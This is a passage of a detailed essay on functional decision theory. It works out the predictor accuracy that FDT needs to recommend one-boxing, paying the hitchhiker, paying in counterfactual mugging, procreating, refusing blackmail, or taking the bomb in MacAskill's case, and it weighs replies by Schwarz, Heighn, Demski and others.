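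The record is also not enough for a more general reason. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, use the same probabilities for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. They only rename the variables, so that a full box becomes survival and an empty one becomes death from cancer. For an FDT agent, the two problems differ only in their graphs. A longer record gives better estimates of the probabilities, but since these are the same in both problems, no one could tell from such a record which graph is right.

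A predictor who relies on a trait can also lose her accuracy when players change how they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the smoking lesion problem is unfair to EDT because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so smoking would not correlate with the lesion. Similarly, if the Scots and the English all followed FDT and knew how the predictor worked, the Scots would two-box as well, and her accuracy would fall from 99% to 50%. A predictor who simulated each player would remain accurate. We can therefore tell the two predictors apart, but only if someone changes how people play before the predictor makes her predictions, because their records from before the change would look the same.

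Sometimes a prediction depends on the agent's behaviour but not on the choice being predicted. Suppose the predictor asks people what they will do and believes them. Some people are honest, so she could easily be right more than 50.05% of the time. But an agent who doesn't mind lying should promise to one-box and then take both boxes, because the prediction depends only on the promise.

Vaniver, commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, advises a player to one-box if she is convinced that the predictor uses features she can control by deciding to one-box, and to two-box if she is convinced that it uses features she can't. Many players would not be convinced of either. Suppose an English player is 99% sure that the predictor uses nationality, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor instead uses an accurate model of each player and is right 99% of the time. The overall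 degree of dependence is then 1% of 0.98, or 0.0098, nearly ten times the threshold. One-boxing is worth $9,900 to the player and two-boxing $1,100.

At these stakes, a chance of about one in 980 that the predictor really models the player is enough for functional decision theory to recommend one-boxing. She doesn't need to know how the predictor works, as long as she can't rule out that it models her well. However, the degree of dependence can also be negative, as it would be if the predictor secretly rewarded two-boxers. If the player thought such a predictor just as likely as an honest one, the two possibilities would cancel out.

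### Does FDT two-box too often?

MacAskill uses the nationality example to argue that FDT fails in Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate it. In two further examples, the predictor might know how the player has acted before, or might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the player's favourite colour and that the player will struggle not to pick the box up. He thinks the vast majority of ways to predict someone's choice don't involve running or representing the player's algorithm, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. But he says the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

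FDT's defenders mostly accept that it recommends two-boxing when the prediction goes by nationality, and deny that this is a problem. Heighn argues in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* that two-boxing is right in this case and that what originally motivated the theory doesn't matter. Armstrong replied to MacAskill that there is no point in one-boxing unless it is connected with the predictor's belief that you will one-box. Another commenter pointed out that an English player gets $1,000 if she two-boxes, as is typical, and nothing if she one-boxes, but can't get the $1 million available to Scottish players.

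These replies are convincing about what an English player should do, but they make it harder to argue for FDT by pointing to how much one-boxers win. With the figures above, one-boxers win $990,000 on average and two-boxers $11,000, as in the standard problem. If "one-boxers leave rich" were a good argument on its own, it would apply here too. FDT's defenders have to answer that this comparison is misleading because most of the one-boxers are Scots, and that among the English, two-boxers do better by $1,000. But a CDT agent can make a similar point about the standard problem, since two-boxers also do better by $1,000 among players whose box is empty.

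A defender who rejects the second comparison but keeps the first has to explain why we should hold nationality fixed but not the contents of the box. FDT's explanation is that the contents depend on the agent's decision function and her nationality does not. But the average winnings were supposed to support that claim. MacAskill's complaint about motivation is right to this extent, even if two-boxing is the best choice for everyone in his example.

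His claim about the vast majority of cases is weaker. It assumes that a prediction doesn't depend at all on the player's algorithm unless the predictor runs or represents it, but one-boxing requires very little dependence. In the green box case, suppose the predictor chose the colour because she had watched this player give in to green things before. She then knows something about what the player's decision function returns for a green box, because a player whose function returned something else would probably have behaved differently on those occasions, and she would have noticed. If she relied instead on a general rule that people like their favourite colours, there is much less dependence, and perhaps none.

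Demski has more sympathy for the objection. He agrees that there is a clear intuition that FDT two-boxes more than we would like. Some simple formal versions of the theory also give the wrong answer in problems called "Agent Simulates Predictor", where the agent can work out the prediction herself. He thinks a future account of what would happen if a function had a different output must handle such cases correctly. He also distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, where the choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, where the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function. He says it isn't clear that we want to one-box when the method of prediction is very weak.

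He then argues that nationality might carry some dependence after all. A Scot could two-box partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she had one-boxed, the other readers would quite possibly have one-boxed too. This would change how Scots in general behave, though Demski notes that a 10% change might not be enough to alter the prediction.

Whether this dependence is enough depends on how the predictor uses what she knows about the Scots. Suppose she fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box. If the player's decision shifts that share by ten percentage points, the degree of dependence is 10%, a hundred times what FDT needs. A shift of one Scot in a thousand would reach the threshold. In a nation of five million, that is 5,000 people who decide as the player does. A player whose decision was linked to nobody else's would shift the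 share by only one part in five million.

Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box for all Scots if more than half of them one-box. The same ten-point increase would then get the box filled if it raised the share of one-boxers from 45% to 55%, but not if it raised it from 30% to 40%. A player who doesn't know the share has to estimate the chance that her group's choice would determine whether the box is filled. FDT recommends one-boxing if that chance is above 0.1%, assuming that everyone in her group would choose the same way she does.

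Demski does not explain when we should make that assumption. The fairy tale influenced all its readers, but when an FDT agent imagines her own function giving a different output, she holds earlier causes fixed, just as she holds the lesion fixed. The other readers' choices would change only if they were computing the same function or one close to it. Schwarz reads the FDT agent as supposing that the theory itself recommends something different, in which case every FDT agent in history would choose differently. On that reading, the relevant group is Scots who follow FDT rather than Scots who read the tale. One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly suggested that FDT might recommend one-boxing if Scotland were known for following the theory.

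A player could reasonably estimate the size of her group at one person or at half a million, and functional decision theory recommends two-boxing in the first case and one-boxing in the second. We know the threshold exactly, but without an accepted account of counterpossibles, we have no agreed way to tell whether a predictor like this one meets it.

### Does the advice jump at an arbitrary point?

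MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where there isn't one. He imagines a physical process, S, that gives people a tendency to one-box and also puts money in their boxes, much as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. In a second version, S no longer affects the boxes directly. Instead, another agent looks at S, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer and puts the money in her box. MacAskill presumes that an FDT supporter would now recommend one-boxing, because an agent is making a prediction. It seems arbitrary to him that passing the same influence through another agent should matter so much, and he asks what FDT would recommend if that agent only partly understood what she was doing, or didn't understand it at all.

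He also describes a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a full predictor. At some point in the series, FDT must switch from recommending two-boxing to recommending one-boxing. He finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change in S could affect which choice is rational.

Several commenters replied that any theory that picks the best option will switch suddenly when one option overtakes another. Demski gave the example of two actions worth 0.999 and 1, whose order a very small change can reverse. Vaniver compared this to a customer choosing between two hotels, who eventually switches to the more expensive one if its price falls by imperceptible steps. Demski noted that CDT's recommendation can also change after a small adjustment to a coin that determines which of two causal structures the agent is in.

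The advice changes from two-boxing to one-boxing at a degree of dependence of 0.1%, but an agent who chooses wrongly near this threshold loses very little. One-boxing is better than two-boxing by the degree of dependence times $1,000,000, minus $1,000, so it is $100 worse at 0.09% and $100 better at 0.11%.

This works only if the degree of dependence changes gradually along MacAskill's series. He seems to have a more abrupt change in mind when he writes of the point at which a mere conduit begins "instantiating the right sort of algorithm". For Levinstein and Soares, subjunctive dependence rests on a shared function, and one might think that a process either computes that function or doesn't. In that case, a tiny change to S could raise the degree of dependence from zero to nearly one. The value of one-boxing could then rise by almost a million dollars in a single step, whereas hotel prices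 change gradually.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an imperfect model only weakens the dependence, which suggests a gradual change, but they have no way to measure the dependence for a process that is halfway to being a predictor. An agent's uncertainty could also smooth out the jump. If she becomes slightly more confident at each step that S is computing her decision function, her overall degree of dependence rises slightly too. But this doesn't help an agent who knows every physical detail of S and still has to decide whether it counts as computing her function.

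In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn rejects the objection for a different reason, arguing that it makes no difference whether anything in the story is an agent because only subjunctive dependence matters in FDT. The agent in MacAskill's example bases her prediction on S, so the prediction doesn't depend on the player's decision function, and FDT recommends two-boxing with or without her. Heighn concludes that there is no sharp jump. Vaniver also doubted that the advice would change, since S comes before the decision in the simplest graph. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, part of a later exchange with the forum user omnizoid, Heighn repeated that MacAskill is wrong about FDT in this passage but withdrew any suggestion that MacAskill had misrepresented it dishonestly.

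Heighn is right that adding an agent doesn't by itself create dependence. A clerk who checks passports and fills the boxes is no more of a predictor than a machine that does the same. But basing a prediction on S doesn't rule out dependence either, because that depends on what S is. If S is a gene that makes people fond of one-boxing, the prediction probably doesn't depend on the player's decision function. If S is the state of her brain just before she deliberates, a predictor could use it to build an accurate simulation of her. MacAskill's description fits both cases.

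Heighn's reply also doesn't address the series in which S gradually turns into a predictor. The series begins with something like a lesion, where the degree of dependence is zero, and ends with something like Newcomb's predictor, where it is close to one. The degree of dependence must pass 0.1% somewhere in between, whether gradually or all at once, and FDT's recommendation changes there even if no member of the series is an agent.

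## Paying a cost after the prediction is known

In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent chooses without knowing whether box B is full. FDT's advice is harder to accept if she can see inside, because it can recommend leaving $1,000 behind even though she already knows what the predictor did. FDT recommends this self-harming act with a slightly less accurate predictor than it needs to recommend one-boxing in the standard problem.

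### The transparent Newcomb problem

In Gary Drescher's version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave box A behind. If the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes because together they hold $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that FDT recommends taking only box B.

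The theories disagree because they use the observation differently. A CDT or EDT agent conditions on it, dropping every possibility in which box B is empty. In those that remain, two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. An FDT agent asks what her decision function should return when its input is "box B is full", and she uses the observation only to identify which node of her graph to set. She keeps the possibility of an empty box in her calculation because whether the box is full depends on the output she is choosing.

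If the agent sets her output for a full box to "two-box", the predictor probably foresees it and leaves box B empty. She then sees an empty box and never acts on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this step lists the full box as a condition, which would make two-boxing better by $1,000. But their sum includes outcomes in which the box is empty, so they are evidently not conditioning on what she sees.

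A policy gives an action for each thing the agent might see, so there are four policies here. The table shows the value of each if the predictor predicts with 99% accuracy what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | 99% | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 1% | $11,000 |
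| Two-box | One-box | 1% | $10,010 |

The predictor ignores what the agent would do with an empty box, so she may as well take both boxes in that case. That leaves $990,010 for one-boxing on a full box against $11,000 for two-boxing. (The printed total for two-boxing is garbled, but its terms add up to $11,000.) Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy at once, but both versions pick the top row here, and as far as they can tell the two differ only in problems with several agents.

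To find the threshold, write p for the predictor's accuracy, and assume as before that all of it comes from dependence. FDT recommends one-boxing on a full box when

p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000,

which simplifies to 1,999,000 × p > 1,000,000, or p > 0.50025. The predictor must be right more than 50.025% of the time, compared with 50.05% in the ordinary problem.

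The threshold is lower because the agent only gives up the $1,000 when box B is full. If q is the probability of a full box when her function's answer to a full box is "one-box", and r is the probability when its answer is "two-box", the condition is

(q − r) × 1,000,000 > q × 1,000.

The left side is the degree of dependence times the prize, and the right side is the cost times the chance of having to pay it. Near the threshold, that chance is about a half, but it could be much smaller. Suppose the predictor fills the box for one in 10,000 one-boxers and for no two-boxers. The degree of dependence is then 0.01%, a tenth of what ordinary one-boxing requires, but FDT still recommends that the rare agent who sees a million dollars in the box leave the $1,000.

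Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and EDT agents would commit to one-boxing if they were warned about the problem in advance. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid learning what was in box B. An FDT agent usually gets the million without needing a prior commitment or a blindfold.

Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which agents do better depends on whom we compare. Suppose 1,000 agents would one-box on seeing a full box and another 1,000 would two-box. About 990 of the first group see a full box and get $1,000,000. Only about ten of the second group see one, but they get $1,001,000. One-boxers do better if we compare the whole groups, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, but two-boxers do better if we compare agents who face the same choice, as Schwarz does. He thinks a theory should be judged by its results across many decision problems, however the agent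 came to face them, but he admits he can't prove this is the better test. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, also supports two-boxing.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

People who would take both transparent boxes often agree with FDT about a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether the agent should pay once she is in the city.

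CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money, since she has already had the ride. An FDT agent asks what her function should return on reaching the city. Count a free ride as zero, so that a ride she pays for is worth −$1,000 and being left behind is worth −$1,000,000. If the function returns "pay", her expected value is

0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990.

If it returns "refuse", she gets a free ride 1% of the time and stays in the desert the other 99%, for an expected value of −$990,000. Paying is better by $979,010, the same margin as in the transparent Newcomb problem. The payoffs in the two problems differ only by a constant of $1,001,000, so the threshold is again 50.025%.

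Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the two problems differently because death in the desert is vivid, or because refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. They conclude that we shouldn't place much trust in intuitions that change with the framing. But this also weakens the hitchhiker problem as evidence for FDT. A CDT agent who cared enough about keeping her word would pay too, so someone who thinks the agent should pay may only be thinking of what she owes the driver.

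The comparison also assumes that the driver's reading of the agent in the desert predicts what she will do in the city. A lie detector responds to what she believes in the desert, so an agent who sincerely expected to pay and then changed her mind would pass the test and keep her $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out for CDT and EDT agents by assuming that they can foresee their own refusal. That assumption doesn't have to hold perfectly. If an agent's expectation matched her later choice only 60% of the time, a driver who read expectations with 99% accuracy would still predict the choice correctly 59.8% of the time, as long as the errors were independent.

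### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a problem in which the agent pays and gets nothing, unlike the hitchhiker, who has had the ride. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed tails.

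Before the toss, a disposition to pay was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 with a perfect predictor, and a disposition to refuse was worth nothing. If Omega is right with probability p about either disposition, paying is better when

0.5 × p × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 > 0.5 × (1 − p) × 10,000.

This reduces to 2p − 1 > 0.01, so p must exceed 50.5%. The degree of dependence, 2p − 1, must exceed 1% because the payment is 1% of the prize.

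The hitchhiker's decision affects whether she reaches the city, and an agent who would refuse to pay rarely gets there. Here, an agent who would refuse sees tails as often as anyone else, and her decision affects only what would have happened on heads. Nesov tries to rule out the comforting thought that some other version of her gets the money. He stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in almost every branch of a many-worlds universe, and that she will never meet Omega again.

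A commenter on Nesov's post defended paying by arguing that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you have to pay when asked. An opponent replied that the coin had already landed and the game would not be repeated, so paying could not improve anyone's chance of getting $10,000. The defender was still using a probability of one half for heads, while the opponent was using a probability of zero.

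The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* page says that CDT and EDT refuse, while updateless decision theory pays because the decision influences both the heads and tails branches. Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as a generalization of that theory. FDT's formula also recommends paying if the agent's probability distribution P still assigns a half to heads. If she updated P on the toss result before using the formula, she would refuse however accurate Omega was. The 50.5% threshold therefore applies only to an agent who leaves the observation out of P and uses it only as an input to her function.

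An agent who does this must also consider predictors she might have met instead. One commenter invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Others answered that No-mega hardly matters once Omega has appeared, but an agent who doesn't update can't dismiss No-mega for that reason. A later commenter calculated that her choice depends on how likely she was beforehand to meet each predictor. With Nesov's amounts, paying is worth $4,950 if she meets Omega, and refusing is worth $10,000 if she meets No-mega. Against perfect predictors, she should therefore refuse if the prior chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega was above about 33%.

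A participant in the forum debates proposed a symmetric version that makes paying look more reasonable. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. With a perfect predictor, an agent who pays both times is certain to gain $9,900, and one who always refuses gets nothing. The threshold is still 50.5%. But this version removes the feature that made Nesov's problem hard, which is that the agent gets nothing in return for paying.

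### Procreation

Schwarz's Procreation case, also in *On Functional Decision Theory*, involves a father's earlier choice instead of a predictor. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that her father would not have had her. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having the child.

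Whether it does depends on the numbers. Let q be the probability that she exists if FDT returns "procreate" and r the probability that she exists if it returns "don't". Write H for the value of a happy, childless life and c for the cost of the misery. Procreating is then worth q × (H − c) and not procreating is worth r × H, so FDT recommends procreating when

(q − r) × H > q × c.

If q is close to 1, this means that the degree of dependence times the value of existing must exceed the cost.

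In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn values a life without children at $1,000,000 and a life with them at $100,000. The agent's chance of existing is 99% if FDT recommends procreating (q) and 1% if it doesn't (r), so the expected value is $99,000 for procreating and $10,000 for not procreating. Given the values of the two lives, FDT recommends procreating only if q is more than ten times r. If we treat the father's choice as a prediction of hers, equally reliable either way, his choice has to match hers more than 90.9% of the time. Schwarz's "significant probability" may therefore not be enough. If the agent were sure to exist when FDT recommended procreating, and still had a 70% chance when it didn't, FDT would recommend a child only if the misery reduced the value of her life by less than 30%.

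Her father must also have had her because FDT, applied to his beliefs and circumstances, recommended it. If she was an accident, or if he simply wanted children, her existence doesn't depend on what FDT recommends. It doesn't matter that he chose before she was born, since Levinstein and Soares hold that subjunctive dependence is not sensitive to time. He also need not have followed FDT perfectly, if a decent approximation is enough. But he must have had a reason to procreate similar to hers, which is that her own existence is at stake.

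A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the father did not face the same choice as his daughter, because his existence did not depend on his choice in the way hers does. FDT would therefore have told him not to procreate, and she could not exist. An earlier commenter had tried to rescue the case by supposing that the father reasoned about his own father, and so on back through the family. But the first ancestor to follow FDT would have had no such reason to procreate, so the objector concluded that no FDT agent could face the problem as described.

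Schwarz answered that the agent only has *reason to believe* that her father faced the same choice. This removes the contradiction, because the belief may be false. In one consistent version of the story, everyone in the family believes that their father followed FDT in the same situation. FDT gives them all the same advice, and the first to follow it has a child because he is mistaken about his own father. But if the agent's father knew that his existence was not at stake, his function had a different input from hers, and she has no good reason to treat their outputs as linked.

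Schwarz objects that FDT agents in Procreation have much worse lives than CDT agents. He attributes this to FDT evaluating an act by supposing that FDT *in general* recommends it. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but says he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better in this case.

Heighn replies that the two agents face different problems. The father follows FDT in both cases, so an FDT agent's existence depends on her output and a CDT agent's doesn't. In Heighn's fairer version, Procreation*, the father uses the same decision procedure as his child, whatever that is. FDT agents then procreate and live miserably, while CDT agents don't procreate and almost certainly never exist. *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 1* repeats this version. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*,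 omnizoid replies more generally that rational people sometimes do worse if the world is rigged against them.

Heighn is right that Schwarz's comparison is unequal, but Procreation* doesn't show that an agent who already exists should have the child. A commenter on Heighn's post objected that FDT beats CDT here only if the agent cares about how many possible branches she exists in. Heighn answered that an agent who exists and chooses as her father did must be someone who procreates. That follows if her choice is certain to match her father's, but if the match is only 99% reliable, she could decline and live happily.

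One can reasonably accept FDT's advice about the hitchhiker and reject its advice to procreate. The driver examined the agent, and her answer would have been different if someone had reprogrammed the agent beforehand. The father never examined his daughter. If she learned FDT from a book, reprogramming her would not change his choice, so his choice does not depend on her program under the source-code test. The advice to procreate therefore relies on the more disputed idea that two people who follow the same theory compute the same function.

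### When the act costs more than it gains

In a blackmail problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, a program will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she sends the blackmailer $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the agent will pay. FDT recommends refusing even after the demand arrives, because the blackmailer rarely targets people who would refuse. This reverses the proportions of the hitchhiker problem, since the agent now gives up the larger sum to avoid losing the smaller one.

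Suppose the blackmailer always targets people who would pay, and wrongly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse. An agent disposed to refuse loses $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for one disposed to pay, so FDT recommends refusing. It recommends paying once the error rate is above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of a rate at which she should pay, but they must mean 0.11%, which makes the average loss $1,100.)

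Functional decision theory recommends the act even when the predictor is barely better than chance, if the agent loses little by doing it and people disposed to do it gain a lot. The table gives the accuracy needed in each problem, assuming the predictor is equally accurate about people who would do the act and people who wouldn't. The gain is what the agent gets from a favorable prediction, before subtracting what she loses by doing the act.

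| Problem | Cost of the act | Possible gain | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 50.025% |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | $10,000 | 50.5% |
| Procreation, with Heighn's values | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | 90.9% |
| Blackmail | $999,000 | $1,000 | 99.9% |

Schwarz finds it insane to accept ruin rather than pay a blackmailer $1. A commenter objected that FDT would recommend paying a small enough demand if the blackmailer was fallible. Schwarz agreed that it might, but pointed out that FDT would still recommend refusing if the blackmailer was reliable enough. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer always targets people who would pay the $1, FDT recommends refusing only if she wrongly targets fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse.

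## The bomb case and the error rate it requires

MacAskill's bomb case has the same structure as the blackmail problem. The agent can pay a small sum or accept a disaster, and what she would choose affects whether she ever faces the choice. FDT recommends the disaster only on one reading of the case, and only if the predictor is far more accurate than it needs to be for FDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

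### Two open boxes

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines an agent who must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes that box she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to predict which box the agent would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if it took Left. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, or 10⁻²⁴. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

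The agent is the only person left in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet another agent or face another situation in which someone has predicted her behaviour. So she can't justify taking Left by its effect on her reputation or by any later benefit.

CDT and EDT recommend Right because losing $100 is better than burning. MacAskill says FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

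The explanation skips a step. An algorithm can return different outputs for different inputs, so an agent could easily be disposed to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. FDT's formula compares the outputs her function could return for the input she actually has, which is a bomb in Left. Changing that output changes the prediction only if the simulation had the same input, and MacAskill doesn't say what input it had.

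### What the simulation sees

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's critique that the predictor could have shown the simulation either a bomb in Left or an empty box. She had to decide which before she knew whether she would place a real bomb, so the simulation may have seen a bomb that never existed. She can still make a prediction because, as a commenter on Heighn's defence explained, an agent's response to an observation is well defined even if the agent never makes that observation.

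An agent who can see into Left has four possible policies. The table shows the outcome of each when the simulation runs without a fault.

| Policy | Simulation sees a bomb | Simulation sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | Prediction: Left. She finds no bomb and takes Left for nothing. Prediction right. | Prediction: Left. She finds no bomb and takes Left for nothing. Prediction right. |
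| Always Right | Prediction: Right. She finds a bomb and pays $100 for Right. Prediction right. | Prediction: Right. She finds a bomb and pays $100 for Right. Prediction right. |
| Right only if there is a bomb | Prediction: Right. She finds a bomb and pays $100 for Right. Prediction right. | Prediction: Left. She finds no bomb and takes Left for nothing. Prediction right. |
| Left only if there is a bomb | Prediction: Left. She finds no bomb and pays $100 for Right. Prediction wrong. | Prediction: Right. She finds a bomb, takes Left and dies. Prediction wrong. |

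The predictor is always wrong about an agent who does the opposite of whatever it expects, even when its simulation works correctly. If the predictor expects Right, this agent finds a bomb in Left and takes Left, and if it expects Left, the agent finds Left empty and takes Right. Few people would choose this policy, but an agent who always takes Left would also take Left if she saw the bomb, and the predictor predicts her correctly.

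Suppose the simulated agent sees an empty Left box. An agent who takes Right only if she sees a bomb and an agent who always takes Left will both take Left in the simulation, so the predictor can't tell them apart. Their outcomes differ only if the predictor mistakenly puts a bomb in Left, in which case the first agent loses $100 and the second loses her life. FDT therefore recommends taking Right on seeing the bomb, just as CDT and EDT do. Wei Dai reaches the same conclusion for updateless decision theory, because an agent who sees a bomb in these circumstances must be facing the one-in-a-trillion-trillion error.

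On this reading, the agent should take Right whether the predictor errs once in a hundred games or once in a trillion trillion, because what she would do on seeing a bomb does not affect the prediction. MacAskill's objection works only if the simulation sees a bomb.

Armstrong also called the case underdefined, because the predictor both predicts the agent's choice and tells her the prediction. He thinks she should take Left if the predictor simulated her response to a prediction of "Right", because she is then almost certainly the simulation. If the simulation has experiences like hers, that is true of an agent who would take Left, because her simulation always sees a bomb, while she sees one only once in a trillion trillion games. For an agent who would take Right, the odds are about even, because she and her simulation both see a bomb.

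Armstrong says the agent should go Right if the predictor doesn't simulate her, but FDT's formula has no such exception. A predictor who worked out on paper what the agent would do on seeing a bomb could be just as accurate, and the prediction could depend just as strongly on the agent's function. The formula would then recommend Left for the same reason as before, even though no simulated agent ever existed.

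*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) cites Armstrong's comment and restates the case as Bomb* to remove the ambiguity. In Bomb*, the predictor has predicted what the agent would do "when faced with exactly this situation" of seeing a bomb in Left, and the failure rate of one in a trillion trillion applies to that same situation. Bomb* leaves out the simulation and the note. It also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb in the right-hand box that would take hours to clean up, which is an improvement because the last person in the universe has little use for $100.

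### The note and the circular prediction

The note in MacAskill's version matters, even though an agent who can see the bomb already knows that the predictor expected her to take Right. Suppose the predictor showed the simulation a bomb but no note. The real agent finds a note whenever she finds a bomb, so she could adopt the policy of taking Left if she sees a bomb without a note and Right if she sees a bomb with one. The simulation would take Left, so the predictor would leave Left empty. If the predictor made a mistake, the agent would find a bomb and a note, and would pay $100 to survive.

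Taking Left unless a note predicts Right gets all the benefit of being disposed to take Left and none of the danger. FDT would recommend this policy to any agent who knew that the simulation didn't include the note, so an agent who found a note predicting Right would take Right. One participant in the forum debates counted eight policies for an agent who might find no note, a note predicting Left or a note predicting Right, and thought that FDT would recommend Right in almost all versions of the case that MacAskill's description allows. There is no agreed way to count versions, so "almost all" means little. But FDT can recommend taking the bomb only if the simulation includes everything that could help the agent tell a real bomb from a simulated one.

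A commenter on MacAskill's critique raised a different difficulty, which arises if the predictor is trying to predict what the agent will really do, rather than what the agent would do in a situation the predictor has picked. What the agent really does may depend on whether there is a bomb, and whether there is a bomb depends on the prediction. The predictor would then need to know the prediction before working it out.

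The predictor could solve this by looking for a prediction that would come true once she had acted on it. If the agent always takes the same box, exactly one prediction comes true. If the agent takes Right only when there is a bomb, both predictions come true. When the predictor predicts Right, she puts a bomb in Left, and the agent pays $100 to take Right. When she predicts Left, she leaves Left empty, and the agent takes it and pays nothing. If the agent takes Left only when there is a bomb, neither prediction can come true.

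MacAskill doesn't say which of the two the predictor would choose. An agent who takes Right on seeing a bomb might therefore pay $100 every time or never, and the predictor's error rate would be the same either way.

### The threshold of $100 over the cost of death

One condition covers all of these versions. Call an agent a Left-taker if she would take Left on seeing a bomb there, and a Right-taker if she would take Right. Both take Left when it is empty, because it costs nothing. Write D for the cost of death in dollars, u for the chance that a Left-taker finds a bomb and v for the chance that a Right-taker finds one. Then:

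- expected cost of being a Left-taker = u × D
- expected cost of being a Right-taker = v × 100

FDT recommends Left on seeing the bomb when

u × D < v × 100.

If the simulated agent sees an empty box, Left-takers and Right-takers both find a bomb only when the predictor makes a mistake. Their chances of finding one are equal, so FDT recommends Left only if D < 100, meaning that the agent considers burning to death less bad than losing $100.

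If the simulation sees a bomb, a Left-taker finds a bomb only when the predictor gets her wrong, and a Right-taker finds one unless the predictor gets her wrong. Write e for the error rate and suppose for now that it is the same for both. Then u is e and v is 1 − e, so FDT recommends Left when

e × D < (1 − e) × 100.

For an accurate predictor, 1 − e is nearly 1, so the error rate must be below about $100 divided by the cost of death.

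Commenting on MacAskill's critique, Demski noted that FDT's recommendation in the bomb case doesn't rely on exotic counterfactuals. We can describe the case as an ordinary game with one player, in which chance decides whether the predictor errs, and the recommendation is the player's best strategy. However, the game has to treat the simulation's choice and the agent's choice as a single decision, so it assumes that the two are linked and can't show that they are.

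The formula also covers an agent who isn't sure what the simulation saw. Suppose she gives a probability w to its having seen a bomb, and otherwise thinks it saw an empty box. A Right-taker's chance of finding a bomb is then about w, and the condition becomes roughly

e × D < w × 100.

At MacAskill's error rate, a small w is enough. If death costs $10 million, the left-hand side is 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, and FDT recommends Left as long as w is more than 10⁻¹⁹. An agent would have to be extraordinarily confident that the simulation saw an empty box before FDT let her take Right. (Here w is her probability before she looks into the box.)

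The same calculation applies when the predictor can choose between two predictions that would both come true. One participant in the debate under Heighn's defence valued life at $1,000,000 and called the chance that the predictor chooses "Right", w, a measure of how mean the predictor is. At that value of life, being a Left-taker costs less on average than being a Right-taker if w is more than 10⁻²⁰. The ambiguity in the case therefore lets FDT avoid recommending Left only if the agent can be practically certain that the predictor would choose "Left". She needs less certainty if the predictor is less accurate. At an error rate of one in 100,000 and w at one half, FDT recommends Left only if death costs less than about $5 million.

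### Three error rates

From here on, suppose the simulation sees everything the agent sees, including the bomb and the note. The table gives the expected costs for an agent who counts death as a loss of $10 million, and the cost of death below which FDT recommends Left.

| Error rate | Expected cost for a Left-taker | Expected cost for a Right-taker | FDT recommends Left if death costs less than |
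|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $99 | $9,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | just under $100 | about $10 million |
| 10⁻²⁴ | $10⁻¹⁷ | $100 | about $10²⁶ |

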